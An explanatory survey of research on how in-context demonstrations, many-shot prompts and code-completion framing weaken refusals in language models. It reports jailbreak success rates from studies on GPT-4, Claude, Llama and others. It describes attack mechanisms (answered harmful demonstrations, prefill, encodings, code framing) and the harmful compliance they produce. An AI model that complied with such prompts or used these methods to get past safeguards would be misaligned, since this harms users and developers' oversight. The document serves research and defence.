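# In-context examples and code-completion requests: how they weaken the refusals of language models

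## Refusals, prompt examples and code completion: the background

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to refuse requests for disallowed content, which is output that the developer's policy prohibits. Instructions for making a weapon are the usual example. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to provide what the user asked for.

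Refusals are learned behaviour, and they depend on how the user presents the request. A user can weaken them by filling the prompt with examples of similar requests that an assistant has already answered and then adding a new one, or by presenting the request as unfinished code for the model to complete. Researchers call a prompt that aims to get past a refusal a jailbreak, and both methods can serve that purpose. They are hard to guard against largely because they are also ordinary ways of using a language model.

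As a harmless example, suppose a company trains a cookery assistant to decline requests for cake recipes. The model has processed thousands of cake recipes and can still write one, but it declines when a user simply asks for a sponge cake recipe. The question is why it might write the recipe when the same request follows a page of answered cake questions or appears inside a half-written program.

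### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of a response, the probability of the whole response is

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\, P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

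Each token already in the text affects the next one, so a response that has begun "Cream the butter and sugar" is very unlikely to turn into a refusal.

The probabilities come first from pretraining. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers take a passage from a vast corpus, cut it off at some point, and train the model to predict the next token. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half scores about 0.7 and one in a hundred scores about 4.6, so a lower score means a higher probability.

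The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. Given a question about sponge cake, it may continue with a recipe or with five more questions, as a forum page might, since both are plausible text. It has no particular tendency to refuse requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the problem as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

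Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT and whose training recipe is still recognisable in current practice. They hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, then trained GPT-3, a base model, to imitate those responses, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. For the cookery assistant, the training pairs would match a request for soup with a soup recipe and a request for cake with a polite refusal.

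Next the contractors ranked alternative outputs from the model. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would prefer, and then adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning so that its outputs scored well. In the version that the team favoured, training pushed up a total of roughly this form:

$$\text{reward} \;-\; \beta \times (\text{drift from the starting model}) \;+\; \gamma \times (\text{fit to pretraining text}).$$

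The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of the last two terms. The pretraining term is there because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the model's scores on some standard language tests. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A later argument builds on the fact that this training rewards the model both for pleasing the labellers and for staying close to ordinary text prediction.

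Many developers now add direct preference optimisation, which does not use the reward model. Each training item contains a request, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For the cookery assistant, the refusal would be preferred and the recipe rejected. The method also removes the need to generate new responses during training, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of modern post-training, the name for all training after pretraining.

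*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained refusals into its o1 and o3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers first attach the written safety policy to a request and tell a model to consult it. They record the reasoning and the answer, and a judge model filters out unsafe answers. They then train on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it in the prompt. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on whether the model refused correctly.

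Refusals of this kind turned out to be brittle. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical information, one worded a little more suspiciously. The model answered the neutral request in full and refused the other. They attribute this to training that centred on the intent a prompt implies, which is easy to leave out. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to $r = h \times s$, where $h$ scores the helpfulness of the output and $s$ its safety, each between 0 and 1. A full cake recipe would then earn nothing because $s$ is zero, and a curt refusal would earn little because $h$ is low. Declining and suggesting a fruit salad would earn somewhat more. As a side effect, the border between a refusal and an answer has become less sharp than it was in 2023.

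*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their counterparts without safety training and found that the token probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens of a response than later on. Even a model without safety training could look safe when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, because text that begins as a refusal normally continues as one. These models are old, and the finding may not hold for every current one, but it makes it plausible that anything that changes the first few words of a response can change the rest.

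### Chat turns, completions and examples

A chat model still works by continuing text, though the interface hides this. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that software turns the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, usually with markers for who is speaking, and often ends it with a marker that opens the assistant's message. The model continues from there. Without that final marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

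A chat turn is a completion with a particular layout. In a plain completion, the model extends whatever text it has, with no change of speaker. The distinction matters because developers teach refusals mostly as replies declining a user's request. Some interfaces let a programmer write the beginning of the assistant's reply and have the model continue from it. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the company's current reference for programmers, calls this feature prefill and states that models without support for it return an error.

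Everything the model can take into account at once, including earlier messages, has to fit in its context window. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some models had windows of a million or more a year later.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied what a model does with that space. They gave the model a task purely as text: an instruction, some worked examples, and a last item to complete. To get a translation from English to French, for instance, one writes several English phrases with their French translations and then one more English phrase. In-context learning is the resulting change in the model's behaviour, which happens without any change to its weights, the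 numbers that training adjusts. Each example, a request followed by a response, is called a demonstration or shot.

Brown and colleagues compared prompts with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%. Larger models tended to gain more from demonstrations. Later writers reserve "few-shot" for a handful of demonstrations and "many-shot" for dozens to hundreds.

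Demonstrations are useful because a model picks up the pattern in them, and the pattern isn't limited to translation or trivia. If the cookery assistant's prompt contains a dozen exchanges in which an assistant supplies cake recipes on request, the most natural continuation of the thirteenth is another recipe. Post-training may even have strengthened this tendency. For the earliest InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to write some prompts consisting of an instruction and several query-and-response pairs, so these models were trained partly to continue demonstrated patterns. Anthropic found that with enough demonstrations, up to 256 in its tests, the pattern could override safety training.

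Code completion has a similar history. Developers pretrain models on a great deal of source code, and programmers use them every day to finish functions they have started. A code-completion prompt presents the request for a cake recipe as an incomplete program whose missing part is the recipe. The user wants the same text as before, but the prompt no longer looks much like a person asking for cake.

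### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Most later work explains such failures using the proposal in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) that safety training fails in two ways.

Developers train one model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. These objectives compete when following an instruction or a pattern conflicts with refusing. Wei and colleagues tested this idea in the spring of 2023 on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing. GPT-4 gave an on-topic harmful response to 3% of the requests when they were sent alone. This rose to 22% when the prompt added a harmless-looking instruction to open the response with words that a refusal would follow awkwardly. With a neutral greeting as the opening, the figure was 6%. The content of the opening therefore seems to have mattered more than the presence of an extra instruction,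 although with 32 requests the gap between 22% and 6% is about five responses.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training did not cover, which happens because pretraining is much broader than safety training. If every cake request in the cookery assistant's safety data is a plain English question, the assistant may have learned to decline little else. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with requests in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 was less safe than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, giving harmful responses to 34% of these requests compared with 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refused either, but 91% of its responses were neither refusals nor relevant answers, apparently because it could not read the encoding.

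The two explanations point to different remedies. Safety training on more kinds of input ought to help if the problem is a gap in coverage, but more data of the same sort may not help if the problem is a conflict built into what the developers optimise. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger would not fix either problem. They trace the conflict to training objectives like InstructGPT's, which balance safety against staying close to the original model.

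One of the prompts Wei and colleagues tested placed demonstrations of harmful requests and responses before the target request. It succeeded on 53% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude also resisted every role-play prompt, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. Developers can evidently block particular forms of attack. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they counted succeeded on each model.

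Wei and colleagues offered all this as hypotheses, which they could confirm only indirectly because they had no access to the models' weights or training data. Two years later, Peláez-González and colleagues still called the reasons for such failures insufficiently understood. They added a third cause, lack of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input can flip the output. Researchers still use the original two causes to classify attacks, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does.

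Researchers usually classify prompts with demonstrations as a case of competing objectives. Peláez-González and colleagues do so explicitly, and Wei and colleagues describe their own demonstration prompt in terms that fit this category. Researchers usually classify code-completion framing as mismatched generalisation. In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) suggest that safety training centres on natural language and may not carry over to code. They also suggest that training on code may lead models to prioritise completing the program over avoiding the risk.

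That last suggestion describes competing objectives without using the term, so the two ideas overlap. Demonstrations also fit both. A prompt with hundreds of answered requests pulls the model towards answering one more, and it is also unlike most of what safety training contains. It seems safer to treat the two ideas as causes that can act together than as mutually exclusive categories of attack.

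### Four neighbouring problems

Prompt injection is the attack people most often confuse with jailbreaking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes applications in which developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then rely on a boundary between the two that the model does not enforce. If a stranger plants an order on a web page to reveal the user's shopping list, and the cookery assistant summarises that page, the user is the victim of a prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user disguises their own request for cake, and nobody else has interfered with the prompt.

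Insecure code is a separate matter from code-completion framing. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, complain that surveys routinely conflate refusal tests with vulnerability tests. Refusal tests measure whether a model declines to write malicious software, while vulnerability tests measure whether the code it writes for ordinary requests contains bugs that an attacker could exploit. A model that writes a recipe website with a security hole has not failed to refuse, because the request was harmless.

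Someone who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals altogether. Earlier studies, as summarised in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), consistently found that further fine-tuning easily undoes safety training, and that even harmless training data can weaken it somewhat. In the paper's own experiments on models acting as agents, however, safety gains survived later training for helpfulness. Unlike fine-tuning, demonstrations and code framings don't change the model's weights, and their effect ends with the prompt.

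Training-data extraction has a different aim, which is to recover text that a model has memorised. Getting the cookery assistant to reproduce a page from a particular cookbook word for word would count, and so would getting it to reveal a private address. The output is objectionable because of where the text came from, whereas a cake recipe in the model's own words breaks the company's policy without copying anyone. Wei and colleagues therefore list extraction as a separate line of research from jailbreaks.

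### Counting failures

Two measures recur in this literature. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a stated judge, human or automated, counts as having produced disallowed content. The compliance rate is the share of responses that are not refusals, whether or not they would help a wrongdoer.

The compliance rate, which is the share of requests a model does not refuse, can be much higher than the attack success rate. When Wei and colleagues put their requests to GPT-4 in a simple letter-substitution cipher, it refused 22% of them and gave relevant harmful responses to 16%. The remaining 62% got neither, which fits their remark that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in that cipher. The compliance rate was therefore 78%, while the attack success rate was 16%. Wei and colleagues did not score accuracy, so even the 16% may include inaccurate responses. Success rates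 are even harder to compare between studies, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are between unlike things.

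## What a model infers from examples of answered requests

A prompt full of answered cake requests might come from an assistant that usually declines such requests but has made repeated exceptions, or from one that usually answers them. The second is much more plausible, so a model that predicts text well should continue as that assistant would. On this view, demonstrations weaken refusals because they are evidence about which kind of assistant is answering.

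### Examples as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed this account for in-context learning in general in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the observation that the parts of a document are related. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model must infer early what kind of document it is processing to predict the next word well. They call the hidden property that connects a document's parts its latent concept. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after Marie Curie's name, GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Few web pages look like that list, but two examples are enough for the model to identify the concept and use it to predict the answer.

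In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the continuation and $c$ for a concept,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c \mid x).$$

The model's prediction is an average over the concepts it has learned, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that a model that predicts this way approaches the best possible accuracy as examples are added, provided each example reveals more about the concept than the prompt's unusual layout obscures. The proof assumes that the text comes from a simple random process (a hidden Markov model) and that the language model fits its training data exactly. Real systems meet neither assumption. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks showed in-context learning that improved with more examples and with longer ones.

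For refusals, two concepts will do: an assistant that answers cake requests and one that declines them. Bayes' rule says how $n$ demonstrations change the odds between them:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ demonstrations} = \text{prior odds} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^n.$$

In an example with invented numbers, safety training gives the hypothesis "answers cake requests" a prior probability of 0.001, and each answered request is three times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative. Five answered requests multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$, raising the probability to about 20%. Ten multiply the odds by $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, raising it to 98%.

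The curve between those points is S-shaped. One, two and three demonstrations give probabilities of 0.3%, 0.9% and 2.6%, so a tester who stopped there might conclude that examples have no effect. The probability passes one half between the sixth demonstration and the seventh. A lower prior doesn't help much. If safety training had cut it to 0.0001, ten times lower, about two more demonstrations would bring the probability back to the same level.

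Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this weakness into a theorem. They treat a language model as a blend of an ill-behaved component, with weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved one. If $\alpha$ is above zero, however small, some prompt exists that brings the model's average behaviour to within $\varepsilon$ of the bound they set for the ill-behaved component. The prompt needs a length of only

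$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right),$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly each sentence favours the ill-behaved component over the other. Putting in the cake numbers ($\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = \log 3$) with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and counting each demonstration as one sentence, gives a little under ten. The weight $\alpha$ enters only through its logarithm, which is why making bad behaviour rarer buys so little. In a further theorem about conversations, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so a user who meets some along the way has to supply more text to offset them.

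Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. Their estimates implied that about three sentences of disagreeable text should make the ordinary chat model disagreeable, which roughly matched what they observed. They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times smaller in the version without safety training. They conjectured from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out.

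The theorem depends heavily on its assumption of two components. A third possibility is that someone has pasted invented exchanges into the prompt and the real assistant will decline the next request. A page of answered cake requests is just as likely under that hypothesis as under "answers cake requests", so the examples are not evidence for one over the other. A developer could train a model to favour the third hypothesis. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, such a model's components would be hard to distinguish, which would weaken the guarantee.

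Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether the arithmetic predicts what real models do. Their equation for the log-odds of a behaviour after $N$ demonstrations is

$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\delta}.$$

Here $b$ is the prior log-odds, $\gamma$ is the weight of each demonstration, and $\delta$ is a discount that makes later demonstrations count for less. The discount is included because earlier work had found that the effect of context follows a power law. Setting $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = \log 3$ reproduces the cake example. Setting $\delta = 0.5$ instead would move the halfway point from the seventh demonstration to the fortieth, so a modest discount can turn a few-shot effect into a many-shot one.

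The experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The matching answers expressed a persona that safety training suppresses, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Bigelow and colleagues placed up to 128 answered questions in the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". They also added a fixed vector to the network's internal activations, a technique called activation steering. In their mathematical model, steering changes only $b$, so it should shift the S-curve sideways, and the experiments showed this shift. The mathematical model's predictions for settings not used to fit it had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's behaviour.

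That is a strong result for a four-parameter equation, but answering "Yes" to a questionnaire item takes one word and is very different from complying with a harmful request, which calls for a page of content that safety training targets directly. The equation also describes averages over many prompts, and the models Bigelow and colleagues tested have at most nine billion parameters.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar law to the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that safety training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made that behaviour harder to learn from examples. If the account is right, training would have lowered the 0.001 in the cookery assistant example and left the factor of three unchanged.

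However, a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism. On artificial data, Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with two forms of power law and a logistic curve, and all four described the measurements about equally well. The Bayesian law was better at predicting the rest of each curve from the first 5%, with an average error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the best alternative. Its main advantage is that its parameters can be interpreted, but that interpretation holds only if the model works roughly as the law assumes.

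### Early results with short prompts

The first systematic measurements of how well answered requests work as an attack date from 2023, when context windows were still short. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. (A different Wei led *Jailbroken*.) A response counted as a success if a search for refusal phrases and a judge model both classified it as one, and people settled disagreements.

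| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

A dash means that the prompt no longer fitted in the context window. The GPT-4 column looks much like the S-curve in the cake example, rising from 1% at five demonstrations to 46% at ten. That increase multiplies the odds by about 84, or roughly 2.4 for each added demonstration. The factor per demonstration falls to about 1.3 between ten and fifteen, and is close to 1 after that. A discount on later demonstrations would produce some slowing like this. The slowing could also occur because GPT-4 would refuse a fifth of the requests after any number of examples, since a success rate over many requests can differ from the probability for any one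 of them.

The figures depend on the test set too. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests with its own judge, GPT-4 rose from 11% to 65% with twenty demonstrations. Wei, Wang and colleagues also derived a formula with the same logarithmic form as Wolf and colleagues', assuming that context shifts the balance between a harmful and a safe component without altering either. The formula implies that examples of refusals should make harmful answers less likely, and they tried adding such examples as a defence.

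A year later, *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reported success rates near zero for plain demonstrations on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model for which Wei, Wang and colleagues had reported 58%. The two teams used different demonstrations, which may explain some of the gap. Zheng and colleagues then optimised their prompts against each target and reported success rates above 80%, and mostly above 95%, on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. These rates show how weak those models were against a determined attacker, but they are less useful for judging what a model infers from ordinary examples, because the optimisation selects for whatever works.

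All these models are now old. The studies also used only answered harmful requests as demonstrations, so it is unclear whether a model learned that the assistant answers harmful requests in particular or that it answers any request.

### Harmless and harmful examples

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) separated those two lessons by mixing benign and harmful demonstrations. Both kinds show an assistant giving a helpful answer, but the request is harmless in a benign demonstration and harmful in a harmful one. For the cookery assistant, these would be answered soup requests and answered cake requests. The question is whether seeing answered soup requests makes the model more likely to answer cake requests.

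They set out three hypotheses about the compliance rate on a new harmful request, given $N_b$ benign and $N_h$ harmful demonstrations:

- Under the total-count hypothesis, only the sum $N_b + N_h$ matters, because the examples teach a general rule that the assistant complies.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only $N_h$ matters. The model already answers soup requests, so seeing more of them tells it nothing new.
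- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter separately. Benign demonstrations may raise harmful compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

The simple evidence account seems to favour the harmful-count hypothesis. An assistant that answers everything and one that declines only cake requests would both answer a soup request, so the likelihood ratio for an answered soup request should be about one.

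Dai and Patel tested four open-weight models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B, Google's Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They presented the demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation, with up to 128 in the first experiment. The final request was one of 1,404 harmful queries from three public benchmarks, and the researchers ran each query with two random selections of demonstrations. They used the WildGuard classifier to identify which responses were refusals.

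In their first experiment, Dai and Patel held the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied the harmful share from none to all. If only the total mattered, the compliance rate should have stayed flat. For Llama, OLMo and Gemma, it generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total from 4 to 128. For GPT-OSS, the rate barely changed, although the differences were significant at most totals. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish the two kinds of demonstration, which seems too strong for GPT-OSS. When they replaced the benign examples, which came from general chat, with harmless rewrites of harmful requests, GPT-OSS showed no significant difference at any total. Because it hardly responds to demonstrations, its results give little information about how it tells them apart.

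Next they fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{comply})}{1 - P(\text{comply})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1).$$

The left side is a log-odds, as in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, so $\beta_2$ can be read as the weight of evidence of benign demonstrations. A value of zero would support the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution. The last column below converts each coefficient into the fitted effect of increasing the number of benign demonstrations from 0 to 31, assuming natural logarithms.

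| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | $\beta_2$ | Change in odds from 31 benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | −46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | −50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | +12% |

In Llama and Gemma, a few dozen answered benign requests roughly halve the odds that the model complies with a harmful one. OLMo's results fit the harmful-count hypothesis. In GPT-OSS, the benign examples raise compliance slightly, though it stays low throughout. The evidence for this increase is thin. Its p-value is 0.011, and the roughly 42,000 responses in the regression come from the same 1,404 queries repeated under different conditions, so they are not independent in the way a standard test assumes.

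Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples strengthen refusals by reinforcing the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. Pages of ordinary friendly help are more typical of a well-behaved assistant than of one that will answer anything, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the second kind is slightly below one for a harmless example. One of their results counts against the simpler explanation that benign text merely dilutes the harmful examples by giving the network more to attend to. With 64 demonstrations, a quarter of them harmful, Llama's compliance rate was 10.5 percentage points lower than with no demonstrations. Dilution alone should have moved compliance back towards its starting level, but not below it.

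The finding held for other kinds of benign example, including harmless requests that sound sensitive and the rewrites that copy the sentence structure of harmful ones. It depended on whether the assistant in the example had complied with a harmful request, and the topic and style of the examples don't seem to explain it.

Dai and Patel could also check when this distinction appears in training, because OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of the model. After supervised fine-tuning alone, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, which means that 31 benign demonstrations would raise the odds of harmful compliance by nearly 40%. At that stage the model had apparently learned something close to "be cooperative". After direct preference optimisation, the coefficient was −0.011 and no longer significant. It stayed at about that level after the final stage of reinforcement learning, which lowered compliance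 overall.

One plausible reason is that only preference training explicitly marks the compliant answer as the worse one. But the evidence comes from one training run of one model, and a stage of training brings new data as well as a new method. Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the "critical" stage in their abstract, but their later wording, that it "coincides with" the change, is safer.

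The result also complicates Arora and colleagues' conclusion that safety training changes the prior and little else. In OLMo, preference training changed what a harmless example counts as evidence for, which is a change in the likelihoods. Both findings can be true, since Arora and colleagues measured only how models learn from harmful examples.

### Order and imitation

The order of demonstrations can strongly affect compliance, though it shouldn't matter if they are independent pieces of evidence about a fixed fact. Dai and Patel arranged 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations in five different orders. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the final request. It was lowest when they came first or in the middle, and those two placements gave nearly the same result. The difference between the highest and lowest compliance was about 35 percentage points for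 Gemma, 19 for Llama, 13 for OLMo and one or two for GPT-OSS.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had already argued on related grounds that the Bayesian account is false. They gave models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 data from simple random processes, then let each model generate more data points before making a prediction. Data that a model generates contains no new information, so a Bayesian learner's prediction should not change on average. The models' predictions held steady over short runs but drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

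One could repair the account by allowing the hidden concept to change partway through a prompt, as though a different assistant might have taken over the conversation. Recent examples would then be better evidence than old ones. This is reasonable, but it gives up the simple sum in which every demonstration counts equally regardless of position. It seems best to treat the Bayesian arithmetic as a good summary of average behaviour when the demonstrations are all of one kind, but it is much less reliable for mixed prompts.

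The dilution result holds despite this complication. In the main experiments, Dai and Patel always put the benign examples first and the harmful ones last, the order that most favours harmful compliance. The benign examples still lowered compliance in Llama and Gemma.

In a further experiment, Dai and Patel tested whether a model that copies one feature of the demonstrations also copies the others. They began every demonstrated response with the same words, either a neutral label or a phrase expressing willingness to help. They recorded whether the model's own response began that way and, separately, whether it was a refusal.

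Llama copied the neutral label into 86.9% of its refusals and the willing phrase into 51.5%. In the latter cases, it agreed to help and then declined. This qualifies the earlier finding that the first few words of a response largely determine the rest. Gemma, by contrast, used the willing phrase in 52.1% of the responses that complied and 0.1% of those that refused. OLMo copied both openings into refusals as Llama did, but less often. GPT-OSS almost never copied either, because it tended to give a standard refusal message.

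Refusal therefore interacts with imitation in at least two ways. In Llama the two seem to operate side by side, so a response can follow the form of the examples while departing from their substance. In Gemma a refusal replaces the whole response, including the opening the model would have copied from the examples. Dai and Patel describe this as an override that discards what the model has picked up from the context. The outputs alone can't establish that, because Gemma's developers may instead have trained it on refusals worded so uniformly that any other opening is very unlikely.

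The willing phrase also raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, as one would expect if it strengthens the pattern's effect, but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel guess that the phrase either makes Gemma more cautious or disrupts the usual form of its compliant answers. A cue that weakens refusals in one model can therefore strengthen them in another, so results from one model don't reliably predict how others will behave.

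These results have two larger limitations. First, all four models are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, none of them close to the strongest commercial systems, and GPT-OSS shows how much even models of this size can differ. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained it to resist long runs of harmful examples, though they have no direct evidence of this. Second, they measured only the compliance rate, which also counts vague or useless answers. Llama "complied" with a third of the harmful queries without any demonstrations. The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the compliance rates themselves, provided that demonstrations don't also change how many of the non-refusals are vague or useless.

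### Where in the network examples take effect

All of this evidence comes from models' outputs. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined models' internal computations, using a simpler kind of misleading example. They gave models classification tasks, such as labelling a sentence as positive or negative, with demonstrations whose labels were either all correct or all systematically wrong. With wrong labels, the models increasingly gave wrong answers. Most of these repeated the demonstrated error, whereas mere confusion would have produced random mistakes.

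A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the previous layer's result. Halawi and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show what the model would have predicted had it stopped there. In the early layers, correct and incorrect demonstrations led to similar accuracy. At what they call a critical layer, the two diverged sharply, with accuracy continuing to rise for correct demonstrations and steadily falling for incorrect ones. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets.

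Stopping early therefore made the model more accurate when the prompt contained wrong labels. GPT-J was right 37.4% of the time when run normally and 47.7% when the researchers switched off every layer after layer 16. Most of the lost accuracy came from attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Switching off only the late attention heads improved accuracy almost as much as switching off the whole late layers.

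Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make those labels more likely as output. They used a toy task to find the five strongest such heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its total, and removed them. Across 14 other datasets, removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, and accuracy dropped little when the demonstrations were correct. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap.

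For the cookery assistant, this suggests that the examples take effect late in the computation, after earlier layers have begun to form an answer. That would fit with Llama's habit of copying a demonstrated opening and then refusing anyway, if imitation and refusal depend on partly separate components. But Halawi and colleagues studied wrong labels in classification, where the right answer is a single word, and most of their models had no training to follow instructions or to refuse requests, though three instruction-tuned models showed the same late divergence. The experiments did not test whether answered harmful requests act through the same kind of head, and even in classification the five heads left more than half of the gap unexplained.

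## How the effect grows with hundreds of examples

In the 2023 studies, a prompt had room for only about twenty demonstrations. After developers lengthened context windows, a single prompt could hold hundreds, and Cem Anil, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic measured how that affected refusals. Most of the numbers still come from their 2024 paper on "many-shot jailbreaking".

### From five demonstrations to 256

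The team worked mainly with Claude 2.0 and also ran some of the tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. One test set contained harmful requests in four categories, preceded by demonstrations of an assistant answering harmful requests. Another contained yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. In a third, the demonstrations showed an assistant responding with insults to innocent questions, such as one about buying a guitar.

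According to Anthropic's summary, the attack does not work at all with five demonstrations and works consistently with 256. The table shows the share of Claude 2.0's responses to harmful requests that a classifier judged harmful. The classifier was also Claude 2.0, prompted with a dozen labelled examples, and it agreed with human labels about 98% of the time.

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated goods |
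|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

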